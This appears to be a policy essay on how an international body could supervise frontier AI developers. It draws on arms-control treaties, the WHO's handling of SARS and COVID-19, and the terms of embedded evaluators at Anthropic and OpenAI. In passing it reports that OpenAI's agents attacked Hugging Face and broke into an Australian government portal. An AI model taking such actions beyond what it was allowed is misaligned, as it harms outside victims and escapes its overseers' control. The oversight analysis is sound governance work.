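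One option is to halt a training run before the dispute over it is settled. The treaty could let the body's head order a 14-day halt when inspectors find strong evidence of a violation or a developer refuses them entry. The halt would then end unless the governing board voted to extend it. The head could therefore act without waiting for the board, but could not close a company indefinitely.

Some halts would be mistakes. If chips rent for $2 an hour, leaving 100,000 of them idle for 14 days costs about $67 million. If the body ordered ten such halts a year and half proved unjustified, fully compensating the developers for those five would cost about $340 million, or four-fifths of the $420 million estimated for running the whole inspectorate. The body would need a high standard of evidence, or a cheaper form of halt in which the developer could use the chips for other work.

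A temporary halt also works only at a declared site whose government will enforce it. It might be very effective against a company in a country that supports the treaty. If a government were running a secret project, the members would have only the slower economic measures or force.

### Who may monitor and who may contest

A quick halt gives the body great power over the accused, so the accused needs a quick way to challenge the halt. Past arms-control agreements may have been weak on this point. A team at a hackathon on AI safety in the Global South used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden to code 128 of these agreements for the authority to inspect, the burden of reporting and compliance, and the ability to challenge a finding.

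Agreements that gave more authority to inspect usually also imposed a heavier burden of compliance, but the ability to challenge findings did not increase to match. Strong inspection powers were rare. Two-country agreements tended to have more inspection and heavier duties, while those with many members offered more consultation but weaker inspection powers. The team worries that an AI agency with near-universal membership would give most countries a voice but leave the real authority with the few that own the chips.

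The results are suggestive, but they come from a short project and depend on how the team scored each text. Part of the pattern is almost automatic, because giving one party the right to inspect obliges another to accept inspection. The coding records which procedures an agreement contains, but not who has to undergo them. For example, the Non-Proliferation Treaty looks fairly mild on paper, although nearly all its inspections fall on countries without nuclear weapons.

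The three cases also support the concern about concentrated power, so it does not rest on the coding alone. Russia protected Syria, and Russia and China protected Iran. No referral would have worked against Russia, China or the United States. The imbalance could be worse with AI, because the countries with the most advanced developers also control many of the means of enforcement. For example, the United States could probably cut off a developer in Kenya within days, but Kenya could do almost nothing about a developer in California.

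Some critics think a system with unequal rules would eventually collapse. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the treaty discriminatory, tested nuclear weapons, and in 2008 won an exemption from the main restrictions on nuclear trade. But nearly every other country has stayed in the treaty, so an unequal agreement can last a long time if its members prefer it to having none. Countries without frontier AI developers might accept unequal AI rules for the same reason, particularly if they believed an accident in California could harm them.

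Governments could reduce the imbalance without waiting for the great powers to give up their vetoes. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make equipment or parts used to make frontier chips, and the EU controls a market that developers want. If they agreed in advance to act together on an independent finding, they would have some influence even over an American or Chinese developer. They would also face heavy pressure from Washington or Beijing, and Dutch and Korean companies would lose sales. If the governments also promised to share those losses, their agreement would be more believable than one government's promise to act alone.

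## Supervising through governments, companies and outside evaluators

An international body can rely on governments to compel compliance if they promise to act on an independent finding. It could also borrow information and experts, and might then need only a small office of its own. Some overseers with few staff have done quite well, so this arrangement is the best argument against the claim that a body cannot supervise without its own means.

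### Complaints instead of patrols

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, distinguishes two ways for Congress to oversee federal agencies. It can use "police patrols", inspecting a sample of an agency's decisions, or "fire alarms", giving citizens and interest groups the information and legal rights to complain. Patrols mostly examine decisions that nobody minds, and miss everything outside the sample. Complaints point Congress to decisions that hurt somebody, and the people complaining do most of the work of finding them. McCubbins and Schwartz therefore disagreed with the many American political scientists who, around 1980, thought Congress neglected its duty of oversight because it rarely examined agencies' routine work.

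An international body may lack the conditions that let Congress rely on complaints. People whom an agency harms usually notice, and can complain without the agency's permission. Congress can then question the agency's officials and, if their answers are poor, cut its budget or rewrite its powers. The UN's Trusteeship Council could accept petitions, but had no comparable power over the governments it supervised. Complaints also arrive after the harm, which is acceptable for a wrongly refused pension but not for an irreversible accident.

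### Steering through willing intermediaries

*International Organizations as Orchestrators* (Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl, 2015) describes how international organisations with little power over states or companies work through groups that already want much the same result, offering them money, information or official recognition. For example, the UN Environment Programme cannot regulate companies, but it helped an American non-profit, Ceres, set up the Global Reporting Initiative. Thousands of companies now use the initiative's format to publish environmental data.

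According to the book, organisations are likely to work this way when suitable partners exist, when those partners can do something the organisation cannot, and when the organisation is the recognised leader in its field. This is also more likely if member states are too divided to control the organisation closely. These conditions predict whether an organisation will try the method, not whether it will succeed. Partners join voluntarily and can leave. They also need some power over the party whose behaviour the organisation wants to change. The Global Reporting Initiative, for example, cannot make a company publish a figure it would rather hide.

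### Checking a rival by satellite

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles and missile defences, and to check each other's compliance by "national technical means", chiefly spy satellites. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal what the agreements limited. A joint commission discussed suspected violations, and there were no international inspectors. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the missile defence treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation until 1989, when it admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar.

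The negotiators had chosen to limit things that a satellite could count, such as missile silos and submarines. Both superpowers had satellites and strong reasons to use them. Other countries had to rely on the superpowers' accounts of what the images showed. In 1978 France proposed an international satellite agency that would have served all countries, but neither superpower supported it. Commercial satellites have since made other countries less dependent on the superpowers.

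### The World Health Organization in 2003 and 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO) has tried to supervise outbreaks mostly by relying on others. In 2003 its rules obliged governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so it also followed rumours and news reports. On 10 February its Beijing office received an email about a strange disease, later named SARS, in the southern province of Guangdong. The WHO asked the Chinese government about it, and the next day the government acknowledged 305 cases and five deaths.

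Later that month an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. It persuaded 11 laboratories in nine countries to share their results, and they identified the virus within about a month. In April the WHO advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong, without asking for China's consent and without any clear legal power to do so. A retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals were hiding cases. On 20 April the Chinese government raised the city's case count from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister. The outbreak was over by July, after 774 deaths.

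Governments then strengthened the rules. Since 2007, the WHO has had an explicit right to use unofficial reports, and governments have had 24 hours to answer its questions. The WHO has also been allowed to tell other countries what it knows if a government refuses to cooperate. On paper, it was much better equipped for COVID-19.

The WHO learned of the COVID-19 outbreak quickly. On 31 December 2019 it found a notice from health officials in Wuhan and a message on ProMED, a disease mailing list. It asked China for details the next day, and China replied late, on 3 January. The same day, Chinese officials ordered laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission. One laboratory published the genome anyway on 11 January, more than a week after others had worked it out. China did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. According to recordings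 obtained by the Associated Press, WHO officials complained privately that China gave them some information only 15 minutes before state television broadcast it. In public they praised China's openness, probably because they feared losing what access they had. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. An independent panel, set up at the request of its member states, later concluded that it could have done so on 22 January.

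Chinese officials hid information in both outbreaks, so concealment does not explain the difference. By mid-March 2003 several other governments had patients, samples and good reason to report, and laboratories outside China could study the virus without Beijing's help. Until Thailand reported a case on 13 January 2020, all the known patients in the second outbreak were in China, and the Chinese government controlled the doctors and laboratories that could have contradicted it. The WHO's leaders in 2003 were also more willing than those in 2020 to embarrass a powerful member.

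SARS was easier to stop than COVID-19 because people spread it mostly when they were visibly ill, so even a response that began months late could succeed. COVID-19 often spread before symptoms appeared, which made three weeks of poor information far more harmful. Still, many governments did little in February 2020, after the WHO had declared an emergency, so better information might have helped less than one would hope. The United States, then the largest donor, suspended its payments to the WHO that April and left in January 2026.

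### The network of government AI institutes

AI's closest counterpart to the 2003 laboratory network is a group of government testing institutes. Nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, launched it with the European Commission in November 2024. China was not among them. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

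Members have tested the same models together, partly to learn how differences in method change the scores. This is useful, and no single institute could do it alone. But an institute usually tests an unreleased model under its own agreement with the developer, and it cannot freely share confidential results with the others. If ten institutes all need the same company's permission, they are also less independent of one another than the 2003 laboratories, which got their samples from patients in several countries.

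### Evaluators inside the developers

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who see only finished models arrive too late to catch some risks.

The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about who would control publication. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, says that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control because they feared leaks of trade secrets. It also says that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack earlier, their researchers planned two days at OpenAI but needed six. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they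 had pointed out gaps. The researchers stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators again had influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report. This risk gives evaluators who depend on an invitation a reason to be polite, similar to the one the WHO had in January 2020.

Anthropic eventually gave outside evaluators fairly generous terms. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have no access to customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings,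 and METR can publicly object to a redaction. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has a lower tier of access and needs approval to publish.

METR takes no payment for such work, though companies supply access and free use of their models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its team would still be judging a business partner.

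A separate METR study, begun before the September promise, gives some idea of what deep access can produce. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the company's July models posed low catastrophic risks, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

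Outsiders cannot easily check this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that this made checking harder, but reasonably argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster. A foreign government reading the report must still trust METR's judgement of evidence that the supervised company removed from it.

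On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

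Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published the conditions of its assessment of OpenAI in unusual detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant them more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

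Transluce itself says this falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That may be true, since these are voluntary pilots, but a government can't plan its oversight around access that may not grow.

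Most of the pressure on the companies comes from the US government. Each company that signed the White House accord agreed to aim for an independent committee of its own board to review its compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### The United States and China

In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also asked who would be at each end of the channel.

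In mid-November, just before the leaders' summit in Shenzhen, VOA, the American state broadcaster, citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet operational and that senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly. After the summit, President Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not say what they would contain or when they would apply (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). The news reports on the summit did not mention the channel opening.

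A working channel could still be useful. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would want to convince Beijing quickly that it had not ordered an attack. Both governments would have reason to be honest, so neither would need inspectors. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and even OpenAI did not realise at first that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Either side can also stop answering. China suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and contacts remained limited even after the two governments agreed to restore it in 2023 (UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*). In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) sensibly want the two governments to make a habit of talking before they need to.

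The leaders' reported understanding on military AI is harder to check. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his statement and the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. According to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough.

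The 1972 method would be little help, because a satellite that can photograph a radar cannot show an officer approving every machine recommendation within two seconds. Even an inspector in the command room might struggle to tell whether such an officer was really making the decision. Until the governments define the commitment more precisely, it is a statement of intent that no other state can verify.

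### Who pays, who can leave and who finds out

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can end access | What other states learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Each member government | Developers, or a member that leaves | Published methods and some results |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, with free model use from Anthropic | Anthropic | Conclusions, without the redacted evidence |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Reporting terms unsettled in October |
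| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with computing and workspace from OpenAI | OpenAI | Findings on released models |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | Either government | No published duty to tell them anything |
| Understanding on military AI | No monitoring to pay for | Either government | Officials' public remarks |

None of these arrangements gives an international body a right to the full findings. This matters to countries with no frontier developers, because they can still be victims. OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government data portal, and an Australian minister would not be on a direct line between Washington and Beijing. Evaluators could fairly easily send their unredacted reports to an international body as well as to the company's board. The developers would object that sharing the reports more widely increases the risk of leaks, so the body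 would need good security before asking for them.

### When borrowed means are enough

Having several sources helps only if the supervised party cannot block them all at once. Suppose three sources each have a 60% chance of noticing and reporting a violation. If they are independent, the chance that at least one reports it is about 94%. If all three need the developer's permission, and the developer withdraws it from all three in half of the cases where it has something to hide, the chance falls to 47%. Replacing one of them with a source that needs no permission, such as a victim or a rival's satellite, raises it to 77%. A body should therefore give more weight to whether anyone can report without the developer's permission than to how many evaluators the developer has invited.

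Some of those sources should be rivals, such as competing developers or the American and Chinese governments, because rivals will keep looking for longer than friends would. Competing developers also have engineers who know what a suspicious result looks like. But rivals exaggerate, and sometimes they prefer to stay silent. If both governments wanted to avoid limits on their own developers, neither would gain much by publicizing the other's accident. Countries such as Britain, Japan and Singapore could partly fill this gap with their own testing institutes, if they were willing to publish findings that annoyed an ally.

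The body then needs staff to compare the accounts. For 12 leading developers, it might want two analysts for each, 12 people to study satellite pictures, chip sales and public sources, 12 to repeat tests, and 12 for security, law and administration. At the UK institute's spending of about $354,000 per employee, these 60 people would cost $21 million a year, or 5% of the estimate for a full inspectorate. They could not enter a data centre or stop a training run. They would need the right to publish without the consent of the states and companies concerned, and to name those that had refused to answer. Their leaders would have to be willing to use that right against a large contributor.
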